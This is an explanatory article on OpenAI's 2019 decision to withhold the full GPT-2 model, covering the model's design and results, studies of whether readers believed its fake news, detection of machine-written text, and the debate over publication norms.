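# OpenAI's February 2019 GPT-2 announcement and its decision to withhold the full model

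## The model and what OpenAI published on 14 February 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that has learned to predict the next word of a text and can therefore write text. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had built the model in four sizes but at first published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It released the other three one at a time until November. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the decision was unusual, since AI researchers were normally very open about sharing the models they had trained.

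### OpenAI before GPT-2

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit. Fortune (2015) quoted its founding statement that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code. In a later description of its mission, when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI repeated that it published at the leading conferences and gave away software tools. It ruled out keeping information private for private benefit, but even before GPT-2 existed, it expected to set up formal processes in the long term for keeping some technologies private on safety grounds.

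By March 2019 OpenAI had around 100 people working on capabilities, safety and policy, and it was not developing commercial products. That month, a few weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, it set up OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the non-profit, to raise outside investment. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in.

The nearest precedent is GPT-2's predecessor, GPT. OpenAI announced it in June 2018 and put both the code and the model in a public repository. Training had taken a month on eight graphics processors, and OpenAI said it was releasing the model partly so that others would not have to repeat that expensive step. Eight months later, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a larger model of the same kind.

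### Predicting the next word

A language model estimates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next in a text. After "the cat sat on the", for example, it assigns a high probability to "mat" and a very low one to "of". During training, the model predicts each next word in a large body of text, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts its internal numbers to make that word slightly more likely. These numbers are called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

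The probability of a whole text is the product of the predictions along the way:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here each s is one word, and the bar means "given". A model that can calculate the right-hand side can also generate text by repeatedly drawing a word from the predicted probabilities and adding it to the text, which is called sampling. GPT-2 works with pieces of words instead of whole words. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 pieces and can take in up to 1,024 at once. For most of its published samples, OpenAI limited the choice at each step to the 40 most likely pieces, which keeps out odd choices that make a text incoherent.

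A model's learned parameters, called weights, are stored in a file. Producing this file takes most of the effort of making a model. Anyone with a copy can change the model or run it without the developer's knowledge, and the developer cannot take the copy back. A paper describing the model gives a reader much less, because the reader would still have to train it.

The usual way to change a finished model is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of text to give it a style or a task. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, for example, and could then have it write a review for a chosen product category and star rating. The first GPT needed a separate round of fine-tuning for each task. With GPT-2, OpenAI studied how well a model could perform tasks without fine-tuning.

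### More text and more parameters

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues, argues that learning to predict the next word should teach a large enough model many tasks at once, given enough varied text. Web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of such tasks. For example, when someone quotes a French phrase and adds the English meaning, a model predicts the English words better if it has learned some translation.

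Training GPT-2 required varied text of decent quality. Ready-made collections of web pages contained a lot of gibberish, and filtering them by hand would have cost too much. Radford and colleagues instead used Reddit users' votes as a filter, collecting pages linked from posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for users' approval. This gave them 45 million links. After removing duplicates and cleaning up, they had slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text, which they named WebText. They left out Wikipedia because many of the standard tests draw on it.

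GPT-2's network design barely changed from GPT's. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presents GPT-2 as a direct scale-up, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. The parameter comparison is easy to confirm, since the full model has about 1.5 billion parameters and Radford and colleagues describe their smallest model as equivalent to the original GPT. The data comparison is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own numbers, since it had put GPT's training text at about 5 GB of books, and GPT-2's 40 GB is eight times that. OpenAI may have counted in some other unit. GPT-2 was, as Howard put it, mainly a larger version of something the same team had published months before. Even the full model's predictions were still improving when training stopped.

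### Results

OpenAI tested the model "zero-shot", that is, without any training on the tests in question. One test, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage and uses only passages in which a human needs at least 50 words or word pieces of context to guess it. The full model got 63.24% right, compared with a previous record of 59.23% and more than 95% for humans. It reached that score after Radford and colleagues filtered out very common words such as "the". Without the filter it scored 52.66%, and most of its errors were words that continued the sentence sensibly but could not end it.

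The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large." GPT-2 scored 70.70%, against the previous record of 63.7% and at least 92% for humans. The set has only 273 questions, so the improvement comes to about 19 of them. The model came closest to human performance on a test that involves choosing which of ten words fills a gap in a passage from a children's book. It got 93.30% of common nouns right, against the previous record of 85.7% and 96% for humans.

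The model might have seen some of the test answers in WebText, its training data. Radford and colleagues checked for overlap between WebText and the tests and found that it had a small effect on the results. When they excluded every LAMBADA passage with any overlap, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

The table in OpenAI's post lists only results that set records. In the paper, Radford and colleagues report that GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language modelling datasets but did much worse than earlier systems on the eighth, the One Billion Word Benchmark. It also did badly at most tasks ordinary users would care about. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look things up answered 30 to 50%. Its summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the same article. Radford and colleagues called the zero-shot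 performance "still far from use-able" in practical applications.

### The samples

GPT-2's writing impressed people. In the best-known sample, OpenAI supplied two sentences of a made-up news story about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a valley in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued it for nine paragraphs in the style of a science reporter. In the continuation, an invented biologist from a university in La Paz climbs a mountain with his companions. He is quoted several times, and the story ends with his advice that only a DNA test could settle where the animals came from. His name and the setting stay the same throughout, which was difficult for earlier programs to achieve, but other details are less consistent, such as the unicorns having four horns.

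OpenAI stated beside each sample how many attempts it had taken. The unicorn story was the best of ten. A report about a stolen train carriage carrying nuclear material took one attempt, and a rant against recycling took 25. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had chosen which samples to show, but believed they were not too unrepresentative.

OpenAI also described the model's failures. The model sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason, or made mistakes about how the world works, such as describing fires that burn under water. It produced reasonable text about half the time on topics that came up often in the training text, like Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but could do poorly on technical or obscure subjects. A success rate of one in two is good enough for someone who wants one good page and is willing to read through several bad ones, but a program that posts text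 without anyone checking it would need a much higher rate.

### What came out and what stayed in

On 14 February OpenAI published the blog post, the technical paper, the weights of the smallest model and the code for sampling from it. OpenAI also put a collection of texts generated by the full model, including unselected ones, in its code repository so that outsiders could study the model's writing without being able to run it.

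It held back these items:

- the weights of the three larger models
- the WebText dataset, although the paper explains how to build a similar one
- the training code, which another team would have had to write for itself

OpenAI announced no timetable for releasing the rest. It said it would publicly discuss its strategy again in six months, and noted in the repository that it was still considering the release of the larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's later account, gives the order in which they eventually appeared. The table below combines that order with the LAMBADA scores from the GPT-2 paper.

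| Size | OpenAI's first label | Share of the full model | LAMBADA accuracy | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 117M | 8% | 45.99% | February 2019 |
| 355M | 345M | 23% | 55.48% | May 2019 |
| 774M | 762M | 50% | 60.12% | August 2019 |
| 1.5B (full model) | 1,542M | 100% | 63.24% | November 2019 |

The shares rest on a count of 1,558 million for the full model, the figure that OpenAI used in August 2019.

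Early documents label the two smallest models "117M" and "345M", while later ones label the same models 124M and 355M. OpenAI explains in its code repository that the original parameter counts "were wrong due to an error", but doesn't say what the error was. It used the old numbers in its May 2019 update and the new ones in its August post, so it made the correction between the two.

The new figure for the smallest model, 124 million parameters, follows from the design in the paper. The model has 12 layers and represents each word piece by 768 numbers. Its table of 50,257 word pieces therefore has about 39 million parameters (50,257 × 768). Each layer has roughly 12 × 768² parameters, which makes about 85 million for all twelve.

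In February 2019, the public could run a model with 8% as many parameters as the full model. On LAMBADA it fell well short of the old record, which only the two largest models beat. The difference between the smallest and largest models is clearer in the unselected samples that Radford and colleagues printed side by side. They gave both models a passage about the monuments of Muslim Spain, followed by a heading on the Reconquista, the Christian conquest of the country. The 124M model wrote about an Emperor of Naples and made a King Alfred II of Sweden one of his successors. The full model stayed on the subject, explained the word "Reconquista" and reached the fall of Granada and the year 1492, but along the way it had a Ferdinand IX win a battle at Poitiers in 1189. Both texts get the history wrong, but a reader needs to know some history to notice the errors in the second.

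## Judging the risk of misuse

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 because of what people might write with it. In its February post, OpenAI listed four misuses:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- producing abusive or faked social media posts automatically
- producing spam and phishing messages automatically (phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords and the like)

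OpenAI added that there might be other misuses it could not yet anticipate. People were doing all four of the things it listed long before language models existed, but somebody had to write the text. A spammer who sends the same message to a million people only has to write it once, but filters soon recognise the copies. Writing a million different messages, each fitted to its reader, would have taken a large staff. OpenAI was concerned that models like GPT-2 were becoming easy to steer towards coherent, customised text, which would lower the cost of faking content and running disinformation campaigns.

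The risk depends partly on prices. A model helps a spammer only if its text does the job more cheaply than hired writers or a simple program that shuffles stock phrases. That comparison includes the time someone spends discarding the model's bad output.

### The evidence in February

OpenAI's samples showed that GPT-2 could produce a plausible page if a person picked the best of several attempts. The closest thing to a demonstration of misuse was the version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, since a model that writes reviews to order can write fake ones. But the February post includes no test of whether readers believed the reviews, or whether they were any better than the fake reviews people could already buy.

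In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said that staff had started testing the model and found that it produced "malicious-esque content quite easily". When the magazine gave GPT-2 the opening words of a story in which Russia declares war on the United States, the model wrote about a missile, its trajectory and a worried statement from the White House. Much of the time, though, it wrote superficially coherent gibberish, or text that looked copied from news sites. Clark said that people could use the technology for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, and "I'd give it one or two years", so his forecast was at least as much about GPT-2's successors as about GPT-2.

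OpenAI did not say in February who would misuse the model, what it would cost them, or how much they would gain over existing methods. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, raised the last point in the same article. "You don't need AI to create fake news," he wrote. "People can easily do it."

KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) responds to this objection. It grants that people already write fake news and that governments recruit thousands of them to post slanted comments, but argues that a freely available program that produces unlimited text of human quality on a chosen theme could still do harm by enabling bad actors. Whether this answers Socher depends on who uses the model. A government that already employs commenters would only save on wages, while a malicious individual with no budget would gain much more if he could get the model to work.

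In issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2024) conceded most of the criticism. He wrote that he and his colleagues had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, although few organisations had comparable skill and money. He also thought they had run too few experiments to justify their fear of each misuse. For example, they had warned about impersonation without running an experiment on it.

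### Whether readers believed the text

The first good evidence on fake news came from two studies with different designs by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. They published the first in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2019, and Majalla reprinted it as *Not Your Father's Bots*. Kreps and McCain imagined a campaign in which a person writes the false opening of a story and GPT-2 writes the rest. They gave the publicly available model the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report on a seized North Korean ship, generated 20 continuations and kept the three most convincing. Each of 500 respondents then read the two real paragraphs, followed by either one of those three continuations or the rest of the real article.

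Of those who read the best of the three fake continuations, 72% found it credible, compared with 83% for the real article and 58% for the worst continuation. About a quarter of the people who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and the figure for the worst continuation was statistically indistinguishable.

The study's design favoured the model. Every respondent first read two paragraphs of genuine Times reporting, so the machine-written part had only to avoid spoiling the impression. The researchers had also discarded 17 of the 20 texts, and the 72% that OpenAI quoted in August is the figure for the best of the remaining three. Kreps and McCain defended the hand-picking by arguing that a real campaign would have to do the same, since the public model could not write coherently every time. That is fair, but it means that the study measured a person and a program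 working together, and a campaign would need that person's time too. Kreps and McCain also noted that it was hard to make GPT-2 argue for a particular view.

Hand-picked texts from the larger models did somewhat better. Solaiman and colleagues reported that readers found these texts credible about 66% of the time for the 355M model and around 75% for the 774M and 1.5B models, which was statistically close to the result for real Times articles. Readers rated one text from the 774M model more credible than the real article.

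In their second study, Kreps and McCain removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, this time from only the first sentence of the Times article, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. Two hundred people per model, recruited online, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the sum to a 1-to-10 scale. The 355M model averaged 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91.

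The rescaling makes the differences between models look slightly larger than they were in the original answers. On the original four-point questions, the averages were roughly 2.7 for the 355M model and 3.0 for the 1.5B model. The increase from 355M to 774M was statistically significant, but the increase from 774M to 1.5B was not, although the largest model's best stories did slightly better, with 19 perfect scores out of 200 compared with 14. The researchers tested the models one after another, starting with the smallest, so some of the difference could come from different people answering at different times.

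In their written comments, many respondents said they could not follow a logical thread through the story, and some suspected "fake news", but none said they thought a machine had written it. People who noticed errors often explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. However, one reader rejected a story from the 355M model because it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

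*All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported three experiments in which readers were largely unable to tell AI-written news from human-written news, but reading the AI-written stories did little to change their views on policy. The second finding matters more to a propagandist, because readers can find a story credible without changing their minds.

### Extremist text

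The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, another of OpenAI's research partners, fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writings. It checked whether each version kept to its ideology by looking at the version's most distinctive words and using a program to sort the outputs into topics. The versions quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources and mostly made similar arguments, but they were sometimes inconsistent. The white supremacist version, for example, attacked Christianity for a few lines before returning to its usual targets.

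This supports the claim that fine-tuning can turn a general model into a specialised propaganda writer. It provides little evidence about the effect on readers, which the researchers had not yet tested, though they planned to survey experts and laypeople. Extremist movements already had plenty of manifestos, so the added danger would have to come from volume or from text tailored to individual potential recruits.

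### Detecting machine-written text

If websites could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, they could block it, which would make most of the feared misuses harder. OpenAI's first detector was very simple and used the frequencies of words and word pairs to tell GPT-2 outputs from real web pages. On an even mix of the two, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, it was right 88% of the time for text by the 124M model but only 74% for the 1.5B model. Larger models' word statistics were closer to those of human writing.

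Those figures are for text in which GPT-2 drew freely from its whole vocabulary. With the 40-piece limit that OpenAI used for most of its published samples, accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. People, however, found text with restricted word choice much harder to recognise as machine-written in one experiment that Solaiman and colleagues cite. The restriction removes odd words that people notice, but it also leaves a statistical pattern that programs can detect.

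By November OpenAI had built a better detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The detector recognised the full model's output with about 95% accuracy, but this dropped below 90% for passages of less than about 70 words, which would include most social media posts. Text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 is also harder to detect. In OpenAI's earlier tests, accuracy fell to 76% on text from a version it had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

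OpenAI considered 95% accuracy too low for a detector working alone. An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a website receives a million texts, machines wrote 1% of them, and the detector is equally accurate on human and machine writing.

| Detector's accuracy | Machine texts caught (of 10,000) | Human texts wrongly flagged (of 990,000) | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
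| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

At 95% accuracy, about five out of six texts the detector flags were written by humans. It catches nearly all the machine-written texts, but human texts are so much more common that even a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than correct ones. This is consistent with OpenAI's August estimate that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

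Detector errors are a much smaller problem for someone who judges a whole network of accounts instead of single texts. The Middlebury researchers tried GROVER, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, on their extremist outputs. It missed most of them but almost never flagged human text by mistake. If such a detector wrongly flags one human text in a thousand but flags 20 of a thousand posts from one group of accounts, an investigator has good reason to be suspicious. Platforms can also look at how fast an account posts, which internet addresses it uses and whom it is connected to, as they already did against human trolls. These signals don't depend on how well the text reads.

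### Looking for actual misuse

Because experiments show only what people could do with a model, OpenAI watched public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising harassment to see what people were doing with it. Solaiman and colleagues divided those who might misuse the model into low-skilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and "advanced persistent threats", which are well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state hackers.

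OpenAI found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. These people didn't seem to know much about machine learning. A few announced explicit plans, but OpenAI saw no working tools and no one sharing malicious code. It concluded that the threat from less skilled actors was less immediate than it had thought.

This method works only for people who discuss their plans in public. States and competent criminals do not, and OpenAI admitted that it could not rule out misuse by them. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, though it did not say for what purpose.

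The evidence from before November 2019 was also limited because the full model was not yet public. A lack of misuse could have meant that the model was harmless or that withholding it was working, and an observer could not tell which. It was better evidence about the smaller models, particularly the 774M one, which had been public since August and which readers found almost as credible as the full model. But it was weak evidence about the full model, which was the one OpenAI was worried about. Once the full weights were public, anyone who had been waiting to misuse them could do so, so a continued lack of misuse would be stronger evidence.

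*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-2's much larger successor GPT-3, reports that after an initial burst of discussion about misusing GPT-2 in spring 2019, there were fewer attempts at experimentation and "no successful deployments". OpenAI also asked professional threat analysts about groups it could not watch itself. The analysts had seen no discernible change in the operations that stood to gain from language models. They thought such groups might not find the models worth a serious investment, since nobody had shown convincingly that the models were better than existing ways of producing text, and their output was still difficult to control. If a disinformation bot writes nonsense even 1% of the time, someone has to read everything it writes, which limits how far the operation can grow.

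This covers only about half a year after the full release, and OpenAI was checking its own prediction. Still, no well-documented criminal or state campaign using GPT-2 seems to have emerged since, though a successful one might have left no trace.

### A thousand comments on Medicaid

The best demonstration of harm from GPT-2 used the smallest model, which OpenAI had released on the first day. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* (Weiss, December 2019) describes an attack on a US government consultation. A federal agency was collecting online comments on Idaho's proposed changes to its rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Weiss fine-tuned the 124M model on 18,896 comments from earlier consultations of the same kind. Between 26 and 30 October, a program on his old laptop submitted 1,001 machine-written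 comments, 55% of the 1,810 that the agency received.

The site seems to have blocked Weiss's computer after 897 comments, and the program sent the rest through other internet addresses. Weiss then tested whether 108 people could tell the machine's comments from human ones, using only respondents who had first shown that they could spot obviously machine-written comments. They classified 49.63% of the comments correctly, no better than chance. They judged most of the machine's comments to be human and a third of the human comments to be machine-written. Weiss told the agency what he had done on the first working day after the consultation closed, and withdrew all the comments.

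He put the cost at less than $100. He had also read 2,082 generated comments and discarded about half, so even here a person was checking quality, but reading two short comments for every one submitted is not much work. The comments were only a few sentences long, which suits a small model whose text becomes incoherent over a full page.

Socher's objection applies here as well, because flooding a consultation did not require a language model. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all content alike, and simple search-and-replace programs had produced more than 21 million of them. But GPT-2 made computer-generated comments harder to detect. Researchers could identify most of the 2017 ones afterwards because the same phrases kept recurring, whereas each of Weiss's comments was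 different.

Six days after Weiss finished, OpenAI released the full model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That statement was true, because Weiss was a researcher and meant no harm. But someone with worse intentions could have done the same thing at the same price, and OpenAI's monitoring might have missed it if they never mentioned it on a forum.

### Later models

GPT-3 came closer to what OpenAI had feared in 2019. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 40% of people who had read five GPT-3 posts against sanctions opposed the sanctions, compared with 22% in a control group. Posts arguing for tougher sanctions were much less effective, and the researchers could not explain why. Stanford HAI (2024), an AI institute at Stanford University, summarised another GPT-3 experiment, which found that foreign actors could use AI to write persuasive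 propaganda. Both experiments found effects on opinion, whereas Kreps and her colleagues had found very little effect with GPT-2, though the studies' designs differ too much for a direct comparison. Extremist text also became easier to produce. Middlebury had needed to fine-tune GPT-2 for each ideology, while *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) warns that, without safeguards, people could get GPT-3 to produce such text with little experimentation.

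OpenAI later encountered misuse, much of which it had not expected. GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's own servers, so the company could see how customers used it, which it could not do with GPT-2's downloadable weights. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. It had capped output length because it worried about long misleading articles, but found that the cap had little effect on violations. It came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater risk.

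In June 2024, Clark thought that all four misuses on the 2019 list had happened, but mostly with much better models, later than he had expected and, up to then, with less serious effects. He thought abuse had spread when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT arrived, because most people who want to cause trouble can't set up a model themselves. The most disruptive use he saw was one OpenAI had not listed, publishing low-grade text to earn money online. He was judging models of the GPT-4 generation. Models have improved a great deal since, so his view of the effects may not hold for current ones.

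## Deciding what to withhold and explaining the decision

OpenAI never claimed that withholding GPT-2 would keep such models out of other people's hands. In its February post, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results and publish them. Its argument for withholding the full model anyway had four steps:

1. People could use large language models to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale.
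2. Some organisations could train an equivalent model themselves, but fewer would do so at first if OpenAI kept the weights private.
3. The delay would give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences.
4. The field would eventually need publication norms, meaning shared expectations about what to publish, when and to whom, and GPT-2 could serve as a case study.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The argument about norms doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. If anything, a fairly harmless model is better for practice, because mistakes do less harm. But the decision was awkward to explain, because OpenAI was withholding a model for safety reasons without being sure it was unsafe.

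The argument from delay depends on how long the delay lasts and whom it stops. Howard roughly estimated the cost of training the full GPT-2. It had about ten times as many parameters as the first GPT, so he assumed that training it in a month would take ten times as many graphics processors, or 80. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month. Ten servers would cost around $50,000, which he doubled to around $100,000 to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy the hardware for about $20,000.

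On whether OpenAI should release the model, Howard wrote, "Frankly, I don't know." He expected a replication to take at least a couple of months, which he thought was useful breathing room. But a price of $100,000 stops small organisations, not a foreign government that wants to influence an election, and he considered a foreign government the most likely misuser. He also thought the only practical defence was for many people to use the same tools to spot and answer disinformation, which they couldn't do without the model.

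### Earlier plans for publishing less

OpenAI had already predicted in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) had worked out the idea in more detail. The report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, and its 26 authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Miles Brundage, the lead author, later joined OpenAI and, according to Howard, was heavily involved in the GPT-2 decision.

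Brundage and colleagues pointed out that openness is a matter of degree. A developer can publish a vague description, an outline of the algorithm, or the code and trained model with instructions. The less it publishes, the more skill and computing power other people need to reproduce the work, which hinders misuse but also slows research and legitimate applications. Brundage and colleagues doubted that restricting code could stop well-funded attackers, who could steal it, but thought that a combination of measures could reduce the risk from less capable ones.

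They also said that anyone who adopts a more closed approach should give their reasons publicly so that others can evaluate them, and that nobody should use fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that serves commercial interests. OpenAI gave its reasons only briefly. Later in February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that a bullet-point list of general risks was nothing like a rigorous risk assessment. It added that independent researchers could not study the risks because they had no access to the model.

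### The case for release and the case against

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published one essay for withholding the model and one against. Hugh Zhang's essay against, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, so society has to restrict access to them. But a deceptive technology, he argued, loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could deceive people by having his enemies removed from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop has made such changes easy for everyone, but it has done society relatively little harm because everyone knows about it.

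Zhang therefore wanted as many people as possible to learn what GPT-2 could do. He also thought none of OpenAI's samples were good enough for direct misuse. He argued that the choice of opening made the model look better than it was, because nonsense is less noticeable in a story about talking unicorns than in an ordinary news report.

Eric Zelikman, in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), replied that text is different from photographs because people tell each other about the world mainly in words and use pictures as support. He was especially worried about astroturfing, or faking popular support. GPT-2 could write any number of short, varied comments in favour of any cause, and knowing this doesn't help a reader tell which commenters are real. Websites could require proof of identity, or people could listen only to those they already trust, but the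 internet would lose much of its anonymity or its open discussion.

The main disagreement is over whether awareness protects people. Weiss's Medicaid experiment supports Zelikman, because people couldn't identify the machine-generated comments even when they were looking for them. But Weiss needed only the 124M model, so withholding the full model did little to prevent the misuse Zelikman feared.

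His other argument is stronger. He wanted researchers to work out how to handle risky models while the consequences were limited, before they faced a serious case. He accepted that someone would probably reproduce GPT-2 within months, and that the governments and corporations with the most to gain could afford to do so. But he thought the decision was worthwhile partly because it forced people to debate how to handle such models.

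Zhang and EFF worried that using GPT-2 as practice would set the wrong norm. Google had openly released BERT, another language model, less than six months earlier, and many researchers had already built on it. EFF argued that private laboratories have plenty of reasons to keep their work to themselves, and that a culture of openness gives them a reason to publish. If a respected non-profit could withhold a model on its own judgement, companies might start to think this was acceptable. OpenAI later kept GPT-3 on its own servers, but it was charging customers to use that model, so it had a reason to do so even without the GPT-2 precedent.

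In a look back at 2019, CSET described many machine learning researchers as critical of the hype and the damage to openness, while people in AI policy were largely positive about the attempt to start developing norms, "even if this particular work was not especially risky". The two groups differed perhaps partly because the policy people were judging a precedent, while the machine learning researchers were losing a tool they wanted to use. In August 2019, Peter Eckersley told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was "a useful experiment". He had co-written the 2018 report while at EFF and had since moved to the Partnership on AI, which included OpenAI.

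### The options in February

OpenAI had options besides publishing everything or keeping the full model to itself. The options differed in who could run the model and whether OpenAI could stop someone who misused it.

| Option | Who could run the full model | Could OpenAI stop a misuser? |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone with suitable hardware | No |
| Access for vetted academics | Researchers who signed an agreement | Partly, through the agreement |
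| Hosted service | Anyone OpenAI accepted as a user | Yes, by closing the account |
| Paper without weights | Only those who trained their own | No |
| Withholding until a fixed date | Nobody outside at first, then anyone | Only until that date |

For the full model, OpenAI chose the paper without weights, and it added the smallest model for people to experiment with.

A full release would have let other researchers check OpenAI's results, build on the model and develop defences. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI and thought it had acted responsibly, told Zelikman's readers he was sad that "tinkerers" could not now build applications and start-ups with the model. The main argument against a full release is that nobody can undo it, whereas OpenAI could still release a withheld model later.

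EFF and Zelikman both thought academics should have access to the full model. EFF considered this the least OpenAI should offer, and Zelikman suggested giving the model to some non-profit institutions under contract, for specific research. These researchers could have run the misuse experiments that OpenAI had not. Choosing them fairly is difficult. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, partly because researchers may otherwise fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. OpenAI began sharing the larger models with partners in May. Announcing a plan to do so in February would have answered much of the criticism, even if the agreements took time to draw up.

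With a hosted service, people use a model over the internet while the weights stay with the developer. Brundage and colleagues had pointed out in 2018 that the provider can then limit how fast anyone uses the model, ban malicious uses in its terms and take legal action against violators. But hosting concentrates power with the provider, and outside researchers can't examine the model's inner workings. The provider's controls also work only while the weights are secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered as a hosted model in 2022, planning to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days. OpenAI would also have had to build and staff such a service for GPT-2, as it later did for GPT-3.

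Publishing a paper without the weights is the easiest option for the developer, but it helps well-funded groups most because they can afford to follow the description. Howard noted that the hard part of a new technology is usually showing that it can be done, and OpenAI had now shown that a much larger model wrote much better text. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI intern who wrote the KDnuggets article, asked whether OpenAI should have published the paper at all. OpenAI believed the underlying methods were so central to AI research that nobody could control them without slowing down the whole field.

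As a fallback, Zhang suggested that if OpenAI thought the public needed time to absorb the news, it should commit to releasing the model by a specific day in the near future. Websites could then prepare, and nobody could suspect OpenAI of closing its research for good. Zelikman said he would probably support a delay of some months if he believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the implications in that time, but he didn't believe they would. A fixed release date also commits the developer to release even if new evidence makes the model look more dangerous. Setting a date for a decision instead avoids that problem, and OpenAI came close to doing so when it promised to discuss its strategy publicly in six months.

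### "Responsible disclosure"

OpenAI described its decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, where the term comes from, someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after the vendor fixes it. EFF objected that GPT-2 was nothing like this, because no vendor could fix the problem of believable fake news and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model. EFF also thought waiting would increase the risk, because powerful institutions would build their own versions while the public still understood little about them.

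EFF was mostly right about the vendor and the fix. The closest thing to a vendor would be the websites where fake text might appear, and a reliable detector would be the nearest equivalent of a fix. OpenAI released the full model without a detector good enough to work alone. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues had asked what the equivalent of a software patch would be for AI systems, but left the question open.

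The complaint about the missing date was fair in February, because OpenAI had promised only a discussion and nobody reading its post could know whether it would ever release the weights. OpenAI held that discussion in August and published the full model in November, which EFF had thought it had no plan to do.

Howard made a more modest comparison with computer security, likening the release of a powerful model without warning to a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw that defenders have had no time to prepare for. This comparison requires only that people get some notice, even if no one can fix the problem, so "advance warning" would have been a more accurate name for what OpenAI was doing.

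### The press and the charge of hype

OpenAI sent information to selected journalists, who agreed not to publish before a set time, and let a few of them try the full model. The Next Web reproduced a complaint by Matt Gardner, a language researcher, that journalists had seen the full model but no researchers he knew of had. OpenAI had received comments on drafts from several academics, which is very different from having them test the model. The post's acknowledgements thanked these academics, including the language researcher Sam Bowman and the law professor Ryan Calo.

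The Independent's headline of 15 February, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), was typical. OpenAI's post does not contain the phrase. OpenAI wrote about its "concerns" and admitted its doubts about the decision. Cockburn quoted the concerns correctly further down, but anyone who read only the headline would have thought that OpenAI had reached a firm verdict. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) still attributed "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI, in quotation marks.

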